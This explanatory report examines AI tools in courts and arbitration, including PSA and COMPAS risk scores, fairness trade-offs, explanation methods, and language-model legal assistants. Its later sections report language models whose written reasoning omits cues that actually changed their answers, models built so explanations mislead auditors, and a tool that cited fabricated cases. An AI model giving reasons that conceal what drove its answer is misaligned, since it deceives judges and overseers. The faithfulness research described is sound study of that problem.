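# AI in the courts: judging its risks and understanding how its outputs are reached

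## What does AI do in courts, and what would a risk analysis of it examine?

Artificial intelligence (AI) in the courts means computer systems that predict, search, summarise or write to help judges and their staff. Courts usually use these systems for decision support, in which a human judge draws on a tool's output, keeps the authority to decide and signs the result.

Most of this work uses one of two technologies. A risk assessment instrument turns facts about a defendant, such as age and criminal record, into a score for the chance of an event such as rearrest or a missed court date. A language model is an AI system trained to continue text, and courts use it for research, summaries and drafting. The two work very differently. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, that most risk assessment instruments in use rest on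 older statistical formulas rather than machine learning. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) explain in *JudgeGPT*, their comparison of courts in Brazil, China and the United States, that a language model produces text by sampling from probabilities, so the same request can produce different answers at different times.

### What the judge receives

For a judge, the practical difference between AI tools is whether they produce a score, a selection or summary of material, a legal answer, or a draft.

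The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial, and its commercial counterpart COMPAS both produce scores. A score can estimate the chance that someone will miss a court date, but the judge still has to decide on bail.

Brazil's Supreme Court introduced a selection tool called VICTOR in 2019. The court accepts certain appeals only if they raise a question of wider importance, which Brazilian law calls general repercussion. VICTOR converted incoming files into searchable text, sorted the documents in them and flagged appeals that might involve one of 28 established themes. It returned "inconclusive" when the match was uncertain, and a civil servant made the final decision in every case. VICTOR wrote no legal text, but it influenced which appeals a person looked at and under which heading. A similar system at Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, called Athos, groups appeals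 that raise the same legal question. Ferrari and colleagues report that the court used Athos in 40% of the recurring legal questions it formally recognised in 2020 and 2021.

Some AI tools answer legal questions directly. With Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, for example, a judge or clerk types a question and gets a written answer with authorities, whereas an ordinary search returns a list of cases to read. Such a tool can draw on the publisher's own collection of cases, which makes it less likely to invent cases, the best-known fault of language models. It is harder to stop a tool from misdescribing what a real case held, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American judges. One judge in the survey described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write on the same question. The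 tool cited 11 cases, 10 of which were fake. The judge did not know which product the clerk had used.

Drafting tools can do the most judicial work, because a draft can contain a proposed outcome, the reasons for it and the wording. The Rio de Janeiro State Court built ASSIS, which connects to the court's case management system and, at a judge's request, drafts a decision based on the case file and existing case law. At Brazil's Supreme Court, a tool called MARIA drafts summaries and headnotes of opinions for the justices to edit.

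### The AI arbitrator

One AI drafting tool that has been publicly described in unusual detail is used outside the courts, in arbitration, where the parties agree to let a private neutral settle their dispute and to accept the resulting award as binding. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers such cases, launched its AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025. According to its launch statement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the tool handles only construction disputes between two parties who rely on documents alone and who both opt in. The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports that the AAA says it trained the system on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards.

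The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes a process that begins when the parties submit their positions, evidence and legal authorities. The system summarises these, and the parties correct the summaries. It then produces an account of the whole case, with a timeline and a list of issues, on which the parties can comment. After that, only the human arbitrator works with the system. It summarises the key issues, and the arbitrator edits the summary. It then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator gives feedback. Finally, it drafts an award, which the arbitrator reviews, revises where needed and issues. The parties never see the analyses of the issues or the draft award.

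The parties can check whether the system understood what they submitted, but they cannot check the step at which it proposed who should win. According to *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association leaves that check to the arbitrator, who is responsible for finding and correcting any deficiency before the award is issued. The association's own early figures show cases finishing 20 to 25% faster and costing 35 to 45% less, but it doesn't say how many cases these figures cover.

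### How many judges use these tools

The best current figures for the United States come from a survey by Jaitley and colleagues. In December 2025, they wrote to 502 judges randomly selected from a list of 1,738 federal judges, in proportion to the number of bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. Of the 502, 112 (22.3%) replied. Among respondents, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve named AI products in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most widely used were Westlaw's tool (38.4%) and ChatGPT (28.6%).

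The headline figure is uncertain. When asked about tasks rather than products, 51% of the judges chose "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen who had just reported using one of the products. The researchers suggest that these fifteen overlooked their use or thought it too rare to count. The judges who replied may also differ from the 390 who did not. In the very unlikely case that none of the 390 had ever used a listed product, the share of users in the whole sample would fall to about 14%. Only six appeals judges took part. All twelve products are language-model tools, so the survey did not measure how often judges see risk scores.

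The answers about tasks are more useful for a risk analysis. Thirty per cent of the judges used AI for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents. Only 1.8% used it to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases, 4.5% to "inform decisions" and 1.8% to "make decisions". Judges reported somewhat more use by others in their chambers; 39.8% said others used it for legal research, and several did not know what their staff did. About one judge in five formally prohibited AI in chambers, and one in four had no official policy.

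American judges mostly use AI tools sold by legal publishers, whereas Brazilian courts build drafting tools into their own case systems, where judges encounter them in their ordinary work. Brazilian courts also have a much heavier caseload. Ferrari and colleagues count about 83.8 million active proceedings in 2023, and each judge closes more than 2,000 cases a year, or roughly 8.6 final rulings per working day. A 2019 handbook documented 14 early AI projects in the country's courts, but that number is out of date because it predates ASSIS, MARIA and the other text-generating systems the courts have since built. Since 2025 the National Council of Justice, which oversees the administration of most Brazilian courts, has required courts to enter every AI tool in a national register called Sinapses. Ferrari, a Brazilian federal judge, helped draft that rule, so the account is well informed but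 not detached.

### Three ways of knowing about a tool

Transparency, interpretability and explanation are different things, though people often treat them as one. Transparency means disclosing facts about a tool, including that a court used it, what data went into it, its formula and its tested error rates. A model is interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. An explanation is faithful if it gives the actual causes of an output, rather than ones that only sound right.

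A tool can have one of these properties and lack the others. The company behind COMPAS publishes little about how the tool works, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum, which a person could follow on paper. If they are right, COMPAS is simple but not transparent. A court using a language model could be transparent about which model it used, on what material and with what error rate, but nobody could trace a particular answer through the model's hundreds of billions of numerical settings. Suttle (2026), a legal scholar who tests these models, writes in *Judge Dread?* that even the designers have "only the vaguest sense" of how such a model reaches a given conclusion.

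An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually caused the output, which is a separate question from whether the explanation is legally and factually correct. Suppose a language model recommends dismissing a claim and writes that the claimant sued too late. The law and the dates may support that reason, but if the model would have recommended dismissal even with dates that put the claim in time, lateness did not cause the recommendation. The reasons a model writes out with its answer are its stated reasoning. A post-hoc explanation is an account produced afterwards, either by a separate method or by asking the model itself. Both kinds can be faithful or unfaithful, and a reader cannot tell which from the quality of the prose.

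### Harm, and who bears it

In a risk analysis, risk means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. This differs from a defendant's "risk score", which concerns what the defendant might do, whereas a risk analysis of the tool that produces the score concerns what might go wrong when a court uses it.

The parties to a case face the most risk. A defendant may sit in jail because a score was too high, or a litigant may lose because of a cited case that does not exist. The opposite error harms the public, when a defendant whose score was too low is released and commits a crime. Moving the line between "low" and "high" risk therefore shifts harm from one group to the other, and no statistical method can settle how much of each harm a society should accept. A court's authority can also suffer, even when the parties lose little. In 2025, two American judges acknowledged that their staff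 had used AI to help prepare court orders that contained mistakes, as The Law Reporters' *Majority of US Federal Judges Now Use Artificial Intelligence, Study Shows* (2026) reports.

The severity of an AI error depends on the task as much as on the tool. An invented citation in a court order can lead to someone losing their home, while the same citation in a judge's speech is only an embarrassment. Severity also depends on contestability, which is a party's ability to challenge an output and have an error corrected. Contestability is weak wherever the party does not know that the output exists.

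### Three questions about performance

To estimate the probability of harm, an analyst has to know how well the tool performs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi split that into three questions: whether the tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than the judge, and what happens when the judge uses it.

Their notation makes the differences exact. Y is what the defendant goes on to do. The instrument computes a prediction f(X) from X, the recorded facts such as age and charges. The judge forms a prediction g(X, U, ε), where U is relevant information the instrument lacks, such as remorse, and ε is noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's manner. Predictive validity is how close f(X) comes to Y. The comparison with the judge tests whether f(X) or g(X, U, ε) comes closer to Y. The question about use compares the decisions judges make alone with the decisions they make when given the instrument's output.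 Those decisions may also reflect aims other than prediction, such as deterrence.

An instrument can predict better than a judge and still make the judge's decisions less accurate, as an invented example shows. Of 100 defendants, 40 would miss their court date if released. Guessing that everyone will appear would be right 60 times, a judge working alone classifies 70 defendants correctly, and the instrument classifies 75 correctly. The judge then sees the instrument's output and departs from it in 20 cases, which is called an override. If the instrument was right in 14 of those cases and wrong in 6, the judge and instrument together classify 67 defendants correctly, fewer than either alone. If it was right in 4 and wrong in 16, they classify 87 correctly, more than either alone. The two results differ only in which cases the judge overrides. A real court could not calculate these figures,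 because nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that existing risk assessment instruments have predictive power, that comparisons with judges give mixed results, and that the instruments have so far had at most a modest effect on actual decisions. They confine the review to risk assessment because its predictions can be checked against recorded facts, such as a missed court date, while the correctness of a legal opinion is hard to measure.

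Language models run into that difficulty too. Suttle and the computer scientist David Lillis took appeal cases on which the judges themselves had split. With no agreed answers to measure accuracy against, they tested whether rulings depended on which model argued each side. They had four language models of varying quality write the arguments, assigned them to sides at random, and presented the results to models acting as judge, 24,000 times in all. All 20 judging models or set-ups favoured some advocates over others regardless of the side they argued. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and over 90% of the time, depending on the judging model. The experiment did not include a human judge who reads a model's answer and then rules, and Suttle says nobody knows whether human judges are easier or harder to sway than the models.

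### Authority and influence

The AAA states that a human arbitrator always decides the outcome of a case. Suttle quotes its chief technology officer as saying that the concept is to "let the AI lead" and have a human review and validate. These statements are compatible, because the arbitrator can have the authority to issue the award even if the AI does the first analysis and writes the first draft. But an arbitrator with full power to reject a draft may still accept a mistake in it without checking, or settle on a figure close to the one it proposes. Psychologists call these tendencies automation bias and anchoring.

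The same gap appears in the survey figures. A judge who would never say that AI "makes decisions" may still base a ruling on three cases that a research tool listed first. "A human decides" correctly describes who signed the ruling, but leaves open whether the judge would have ruled the same way with a different score, selection of cases or draft, or without any of these.

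## How does a risk score reach its number, and can it be explained?

A risk assessment instrument usually assigns points to facts in a defendant's record, adds them up and converts the total into a score on a short scale. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is the easiest to follow, because its developers publish all the point values. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation created it in 2013 for judges deciding, soon after an arrest, on what terms to release a defendant until the case ends.

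### A score worked by hand

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine factors from official records to make three predictions: whether the defendant will miss a court hearing, whether they will be arrested again, and whether they will be arrested for a violent offence. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, an initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, publishes the point tables in its guide *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

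Daniel, an invented defendant, is 22. Police have arrested him for theft while he awaits trial on an earlier charge. He has one misdemeanor conviction, for which he paid a fine, and he missed one hearing last year. A dash in the table means the factor does not count towards that prediction.

| Factor | Daniel | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 22 | – | 2 | – |
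| Current violent offence | No | – | – | 0 |
| Pending charge | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior violent conviction | None | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed hearing in past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed hearing before that | None | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to jail or prison | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | **4** | **7** | **2** |
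| **Result** | | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **No flag** |

Four points for missed hearings convert to a score of 4, and seven points for new arrests convert to a 5. A violence flag requires at least four points. Tuolumne County (2024), in California, reports the outcomes for these scores in the places where researchers developed and tested the PSA. A person with a 4 for missed hearings was 73% likely to come to court, and a person with a 5 for new arrests was 55% likely to avoid a new arrest.

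Anyone can do this sum in a minute, but Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) forbids courts to do it by hand, to avoid human error. It also requires the report on each defendant to list the result for every factor, so a defence lawyer can check for wrong entries.

Local officials write a matrix that turns each pair of PSA scores into conditions of release; the PSA itself makes no recommendation. In Tuolumne County, Daniel's scores put him on Level 3, with court reminders, monthly record checks and automated check-ins. The Superior Court of Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* uses the same percentages but puts him on Level 2, with check-ins by phone. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) describes an older kind of matrix used in Dane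 County, Wisconsin. Except for the most serious charges, that matrix recommended release on a signature if both scores were below 5 and cash bail otherwise, so it would have recommended cash bail for Daniel. The PSA's backers replaced that framework in 2018, and Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* now advises against any matrix that recommends detention or money bail.

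Small facts can matter a great deal near a cut-off. If police had arrested Daniel after his 23rd birthday, he would have had five points for new arrests instead of seven, his score would have dropped to 4, and Dane County's matrix would have recommended release on a signature. A county's definitions can also change the score. Suppose Daniel had pleaded guilty to the earlier charge, also a misdemeanor, and was waiting for his sentence. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), a county that treats sentencing as the end of a case counts this as a pending charge, while a county that treats the plea as the end counts it as a conviction. Since he already has a misdemeanor conviction, a second one adds no points. The same facts would give him a new-arrest score of 5 in the first county, with a 55% chance of staying free of arrest, and 3 in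 the second, with a 78% chance.

### What researchers could reconstruct of COMPAS

COMPAS, owned by Equivant (formerly Northpointe), does the same kind of job with a secret formula. That secrecy is one reason a defendant named Loomis challenged its use in Wisconsin. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that COMPAS has been used to assess over one million offenders since 1998. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, COMPAS uses answers to 137 questions, such as whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. It produces scores from 1 to 10, labelled low (1–4), medium (5–7) and high (8–10).

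The company documents the form of the calculation but not the weights. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, report that COMPAS first combines the answers into subscales and then adds these up with two facts about age. For violent reoffending, the raw score is:

−w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

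Each w is an undisclosed weight. Rudin and colleagues tested this description on records from Broward County, Florida, most of which the news organisation ProPublica had made public. They plotted raw scores against age and looked at the lowest score for each age. People with these scores often had no criminal history, so age should account for nearly all of their score, and the documented formula would put them on a straight line. Instead, the lowest scores for general reoffending followed a bent line, falling by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

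This suggests that the company's description is wrong or at least misleading, but the reconstruction is partial. The researchers had none of the 22 questionnaire items used in the education and work subscale and the substance abuse subscale, so they had to assume that people at the lower edge scored the minimum on them. They also found people with long criminal histories and low scores. Without the formula, they couldn't tell whether the low scores came from typing errors, calculation errors or the intended design.

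Dressel and Farid (2018) found in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* that a linear formula with only two inputs, age and number of prior convictions, predicted reoffending almost as well as COMPAS did. So did people with little or no criminal justice expertise who answered an online survey. COMPAS's other questions therefore added little accuracy on those data. COMPAS may still use the answers to them, because two formulas can be right equally often and still disagree about particular people.

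Dressel and Farid's result about lay people is weaker than it looks. *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with nearly identical results, but found that algorithms beat people in three other datasets. Lin and colleagues also point out that one of Dressel and Farid's accuracy measures pooled the answers of many participants. A pooled answer is often better than an individual's, and a judge normally decides alone.

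### Accuracy and calibration

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of these instruments by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen defendant whom police later arrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant whom they did not, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2021 systematic review by Desmarais and colleagues, which found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS. An instrument in that range ranks 27 to 36 of every 100 such pairs wrongly.

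For the PSA alone, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *The Public Safety Assessment* (2021) gives a range of 0.55 to 0.68, which it describes as "fair" to "good". Those labels are generous, and the organisation promotes the tool. A study of more than 168,000 cases in Kentucky found values above 0.64 for all three predictions. In Harris County, Texas, the value for missed hearings was only 0.55, barely better than chance.

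The percentage of correct predictions would be a worse guide, particularly for rare events. In the data used to develop the PSA, 4–11% of people with a violence flag had a new violent arrest, compared with 1–3% of people without the flag. The flag does identify a higher-risk group, but at least 89% of flagged people had no such arrest, and a tool that never flagged anyone would have been right at least 89% of the time. Guidance from Arizona Courts nevertheless recommends maximum conditions for any flagged defendant who is released.

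AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure whether the probabilities are accurate. If an instrument halved every probability it reported, its AUC would stay the same, but every probability would be wrong. An instrument is calibrated if, among people it gives a 10% chance of arrest, about 10% are arrested, and likewise for other probabilities. A judge who reads "55% likely to stay arrest-free" needs calibration more than ranking, because the decision depends on how large the risk is.

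Calibration can also fail when a tool moves to a new place. Tuolumne County took its percentages from the sites where the tool was developed and plans to replace them when it has local figures. Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)*, which describes the PSA as locally validated, gives a person with Daniel's new-arrest score a 74% chance of staying free of arrest. His estimated risk of arrest is therefore 26% there and 45% in Tuolumne. The steps of the scale may also be uneven. Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) found weak evidence that failures did not rise by a similar amount with each extra point on the missed-hearings scale, while the steps for new arrests were mostly regular. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report calibration.

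### What an open formula leaves unexplained

Daniel can check every step of his score and still not know that the PSA predicts arrests rather than crimes. It counts a new arrest or summons whether or not the person is guilty, and it misses every offence that police never trace to anyone. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, its residents will be arrested more often for the same behaviour. Critics argue that such records carry racial bias into any instrument built on them. Although it doesn't remove any racial bias from the records, Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) rightly answer in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* that judges and bail guidelines rely on the same records.

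The table also doesn't explain why each factor earns the points it does. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the points appear to come from logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers. A pending charge earns three points because of how strongly pending charges were associated with new arrests in past data, but this association doesn't prove that they cause new arrests.

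According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the PSA's developers started with 1.5 million cases but could use only about half, because in the others the courts had detained the person or the records were incomplete. The weights are therefore based on people whom judges chose to release. If judges released young men with pending charges only when they had a job and a family to go home to, the data would make such men look safer than they are as a group. Later studies can have the same problem. Policy Research Associates (2025), for example, tested the PSA in Pennington County only on people whom the court had released on a personal promise to return.

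Then there is the threshold, the point at which a score leads to stricter treatment. Let p be the probability of a new arrest. Count the harm of restricting someone needlessly as 1, and the harm of an arrest that restriction would have prevented as c. Restriction does less expected harm than release when p × c is greater than (1 − p) × 1, which is the same as:

p > 1 / (1 + c)

If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%, and Daniel, at 45%, falls below it. If a preventable arrest is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%, and he is well above it. No amount of data can determine c. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) used early data from a trial in Dane County to estimate which recommendations would be best. They found that the PSA's recommendations may be needlessly severe unless a county considers new crimes and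 missed hearings very harmful. Ben-Michael and colleagues similarly found that the county could safely have given the violence flag to fewer people if it put a low enough weight on violent crime.

The calculation also assumes that restricting defendants prevents arrests, which is doubtful for the conditions in most matrices. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* reports that studies have not shown that pretrial monitoring reduces arrests, except for one that found a benefit only after 180 days.

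### Why two measures of fairness can conflict

*Algorithmic fairness*, an article on regulating risk assessment tools, recounts ProPublica's 2016 analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County. The analysis found that Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years were almost twice as likely as white ones to be labelled higher risk. White defendants who did reoffend were almost twice as likely as Black ones to be labelled low risk. Northpointe rejected the charge of bias, using a different definition of fairness.

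The dispute is partly about arithmetic. Suppose police later arrest 40 of the 100 people released in Group A and 30 of the 100 released in Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 50 (30 arrested) | 25 (15 arrested) |
| Labelled low risk | 50 (10 arrested) | 75 (15 arrested) |
| Arrest rate among "high risk" | 60% | 60% |
| Arrest rate among "low risk" | 20% | 20% |
| Never arrested, but labelled high risk | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
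| Arrested, but labelled low risk | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The labels mean the same thing in both groups, which makes them fair by one reasonable definition. They are unfair by another, because a person in Group A who stays out of trouble is more than twice as likely to get the wrong label as a similar person in the other group. This gap comes from the difference in base rates, the share of each group whom police arrest, even though nobody has treated the groups differently.

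The general rule follows from the definitions. Let p be the base rate, v the arrest rate among people labelled high risk, and m the share of arrested people whom the tool labelled low risk. The false alarm rate, meaning the share of people never arrested who have a high-risk label, is then:

p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

For Group A, this gives 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.75, or 33%. If p differs between two groups, then v, m and the false alarm rate cannot all be the same for both groups unless the tool raises no false alarms, so someone has to choose which inequality to accept.

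Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, so the disparity alone isn't evidence of a hidden racial factor. The finding doesn't show that COMPAS is fair either, because the base rates in Broward County came from police and court records. If those records overstate one group's offending, a tool can be perfectly calibrated to them and still be biased about that group's actual conduct.

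A court can at least test calibration between groups. Wang and colleagues did so in Kentucky for two new models and for the PSA's new-arrest score. The new models were nearly calibrated between Black and white people and between men and women, but the PSA was not calibrated at higher scores. However, they tested the PSA against convictions over two years, and its designers built it to predict arrests before trial.

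### Simple models against complex ones

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that courts should use interpretable models instead of secret or highly complex ones. With Wang and Coker, she gives the practical reason that clerks make mistakes. A wrong entry among 137 inputs is hard to find, and a defendant can't recalculate a secret score to see whether the error matters. Transparency gives the people with the strongest reason to look for mistakes a way to find them, but it doesn't prevent them. Rudin, Wang and Coker mention a transparent system in which an error contributed to the release of a man who then committed a murder.

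Rudin and colleagues argue that courts don't need to accept secret models to encourage research, because academics already produce equally accurate ones for free. They are responding to the usual defence of secrecy, which is that companies won't invest in a product that anyone can copy.

A stronger objection to simple formulas is that complex models can predict more accurately. They can pick up combinations of factors that a simple sum misses. For example, a pending charge might matter much more for a young defendant than for an old one. If the improvement were large, insisting on a simple formula would mean jailing more people who pose no danger or releasing more who do.

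Wang and colleagues used records from Broward County and Kentucky to build interpretable and complex models that predicted six categories of crime over six months and over two years. The complex models were not significantly better on any of the twelve prediction problems. The interpretable models also generally predicted better than COMPAS and the PSA. Some interpretable models were one-page tables of points like the PSA's, which a judge could memorise, while others needed a set of graphs and would take some study.

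These results deserve some caution because Rudin is an author of both papers and her group develops models of this kind. The comparison with existing tools was also uneven, since Wang and colleagues trained their models on local records to predict the same outcomes they then tested. This helps explain why their models outperformed COMPAS and the PSA, but it doesn't affect the finding that simple models did as well as complex ones, because both used the same data. Wang and colleagues also found that models built in one state tended to do worse in the other, so where the data come from may matter more than how complex the model is.

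Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the wider evidence on whether machine learning predicts better than older methods as mixed. They suggest this is because complex models gain most from rich material such as text, sound or video, while a criminal record can be reduced to a few facts like age and past convictions. They found only one advanced machine-learning system in use for this kind of prediction, at Pennsylvania's parole board. It averages the results of many decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions. A court would therefore lose little accuracy by demanding a formula it can read for scores based on criminal records. The evidence doesn't extend to tools that work on whole case files.

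### Explaining a complex model afterwards

Where a court does have a complex model, analysts can attach a post-hoc explanation to each output. Shapley values divide the credit for an output among the inputs. They come from game theory, where they split a joint payment among players according to what each one adds. For input i the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

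Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs other than i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the analyst fixes the inputs in S at the defendant's values and lets the rest vary. The sum, which covers every possible S, is equivalent to adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change in v when input i is added.

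Suppose a model gives an average risk of 30%. Accounting only for a defendant's young age raises it to 40%, accounting only for his pending charge raises it to 45%, and accounting for both raises it to 70%. Age adds 10 points if it is considered first and 25 if it is considered second, so its Shapley value is the average, 17.5. The pending charge adds 15 points if first and 30 if second, for an average of 22.5. Together the two values account for the whole 40-point rise. But 15 of those points arise only because the defendant is both young and facing another charge, and the method splits them equally between the two factors.

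The analyst also has to decide how the other inputs should vary. To find the average output for a 22-year-old, one analyst might fill in pending charges from the records of all defendants, and another only from those of young defendants. If young defendants have more pending charges, the second method attributes some of the effect of those charges to age. The two analysts will then report different values for the same model and person.

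A Shapley value applies only to the model it came from. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* describes an experiment with 7,214 COMPAS records in which researchers generated 350 nearly optimal models to study how much six factors, including race, mattered. A factor that matters in one of those models may matter less in another that predicts about as well.

A local approximation replaces the complex model with a simple one near a single case. The analyst makes small changes to the defendant's data, records the model's output each time, and fits a weighted sum to the results, giving most influence to the closest cases. The weights serve as the explanation, but they depend on how wide a range of cases the approximation covers. For Daniel's new-arrest score, an approximation that covers ages 20 to 22 gives age no weight, since everyone in that range gets the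 same two points, while one that extends to age 26 gives age a clear effect.

A counterfactual statement names a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. "If you had been 23, the recommendation would have been release on a signature" is true of Daniel under Dane County's matrix. It is easy to understand and needs no access to the formula. But removing the pending charge, the conviction or the missed hearing would also bring his new-arrest score below 5, so a statement naming any one of them would be equally true. The choice affects whether Daniel seems to have brought the result on himself, as he would if a report mentioned only the missed hearing, or to have been unlucky, as he would if it mentioned only his age.

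So the methods can disagree about Daniel without anyone having made an error. Shapley values for his new-arrest points, measured against a person with no points, are 3 for the pending charge, 2 for age and 1 each for the conviction and the missed hearing. The counterfactual statements give all four factors equal weight, and the narrower local approximation leaves age out. With the PSA, a reader can see why by checking the table of points. A complex model has no such table, and a court that receives only one of these explanations may not realise that another method would have emphasised different factors. Developers can also design a model so that its post-hoc explanations mislead an auditor.

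Explanations of COMPAS scores are hard to check because the formula is secret. ProPublica's study used a regression to explain the scores and concluded that being Black raised a defendant's score even after allowing for criminal history and sex. The regression assumed that the effect of age was linear. When Rudin and colleagues instead subtracted a nonlinear age effect from the scores, they found that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race. They criticize other attempts to imitate COMPAS for leaving out the questionnaire answers, because a model without them will attribute to age the effect of any answers that correlate with age. Their own age curve also rests on assumptions about the missing answers, and only Equivant has the formula needed to check it.

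## Do a language model's written reasons show how it reached a legal answer?

A language model produces its written reasons by the same process as its answer, so the reasons are further output to check, not a record of how the model reached the answer. To find out what an answer depended on, researchers change something in the question and see whether the answer changes.

### How a model writes an answer and its reasons

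A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. It takes all the text so far, including the question and any attached documents, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

Suppose a judge asks whether to dismiss a claim, and the model has written "The court should". It might give "dismiss" a 60% probability of coming next, "allow" 35%, and all other tokens a combined 5%. A setting called temperature controls how the software chooses among them. At zero, it always takes the most probable token. At higher settings, it sometimes takes a less probable one, so the same question can produce opposite recommendations.

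The model writes its stated reasoning in the same way, one token at a time. Users can ask for this reasoning by telling the model to think step by step, and developers have trained some models, known as reasoning models, to write long reasoning before they answer. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, because the model calculates each new token from all the text so far. For example, once the model has written that the claimant sued two months late, "dismiss" becomes more likely. But the original question is also part of that text, and something in it may lead the model to "dismiss" regardless of the reasoning.

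*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes unfaithful reasoning using a chain of a question e₁, an intermediate step e₂ and an answer e₃. The model produces the step with probability p(e₂ | e₁), and then the answer with probability p(e₃ | e₁, e₂). In stepwise reasoning, the answer follows from the intermediate step. In skip-step reasoning, the answer follows from the question alone, so the step has no effect on it.

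To find out whether a written step affected the model's recommendation, a tester has to change the step, because the model can write exactly the same text either way. Suppose the tester replaces "the claimant sued two months late" with "the claimant sued in time". If the recommendation changes from "dismiss" to "allow", the step mattered. If it is still "dismiss", the step didn't.

Written reasons that don't show how a model reached its answer are particularly hard to spot in law, because a difficult case usually offers respectable reasons for either result. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) used 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They had a model condense each case into five paragraphs with changed names, then asked three models from 2024 each question 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named different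 winners in different runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%.

A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers weighed the arguments differently. One question depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech was no more extensive than necessary. The models wrote that it met this test in the runs that upheld the restriction and that it failed in the others.

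The facts, the law and the wording were the same every time, so none of them can explain why one run favoured the first party and another the second. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest the cause was tiny differences in rounding or in the order of calculations on the companies' servers, but they couldn't check because the models are proprietary. The written reasons may well have led to the conclusion within each run, but they don't explain why that run gave more weight to one side.

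Newer models still sometimes give different answers to the same legal question. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, repeatedly asked models, mostly from 2025, to decide split appeals without seeing any arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave their most common answer to a question 89 to 97% of the time, and the least consistent small model did so 71% of the time. These figures come from a different measure, so they don't show whether instability has fallen since 2024.

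### Testing reasons with a planted cue

The standard test of faithfulness starts with a question and a record of the model's answer. The researcher then asks the question again with an added cue that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the cue influenced it. The researcher then checks whether the stated reasoning acknowledges the cue:

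faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue / all influenced answers

In a court case, the cue might be a remark in the file that a respected retired judge thinks the claimant should lose. If that remark changes the model's recommendation but the written reasons discuss only time limits, something that changed the outcome is missing from the reasons.

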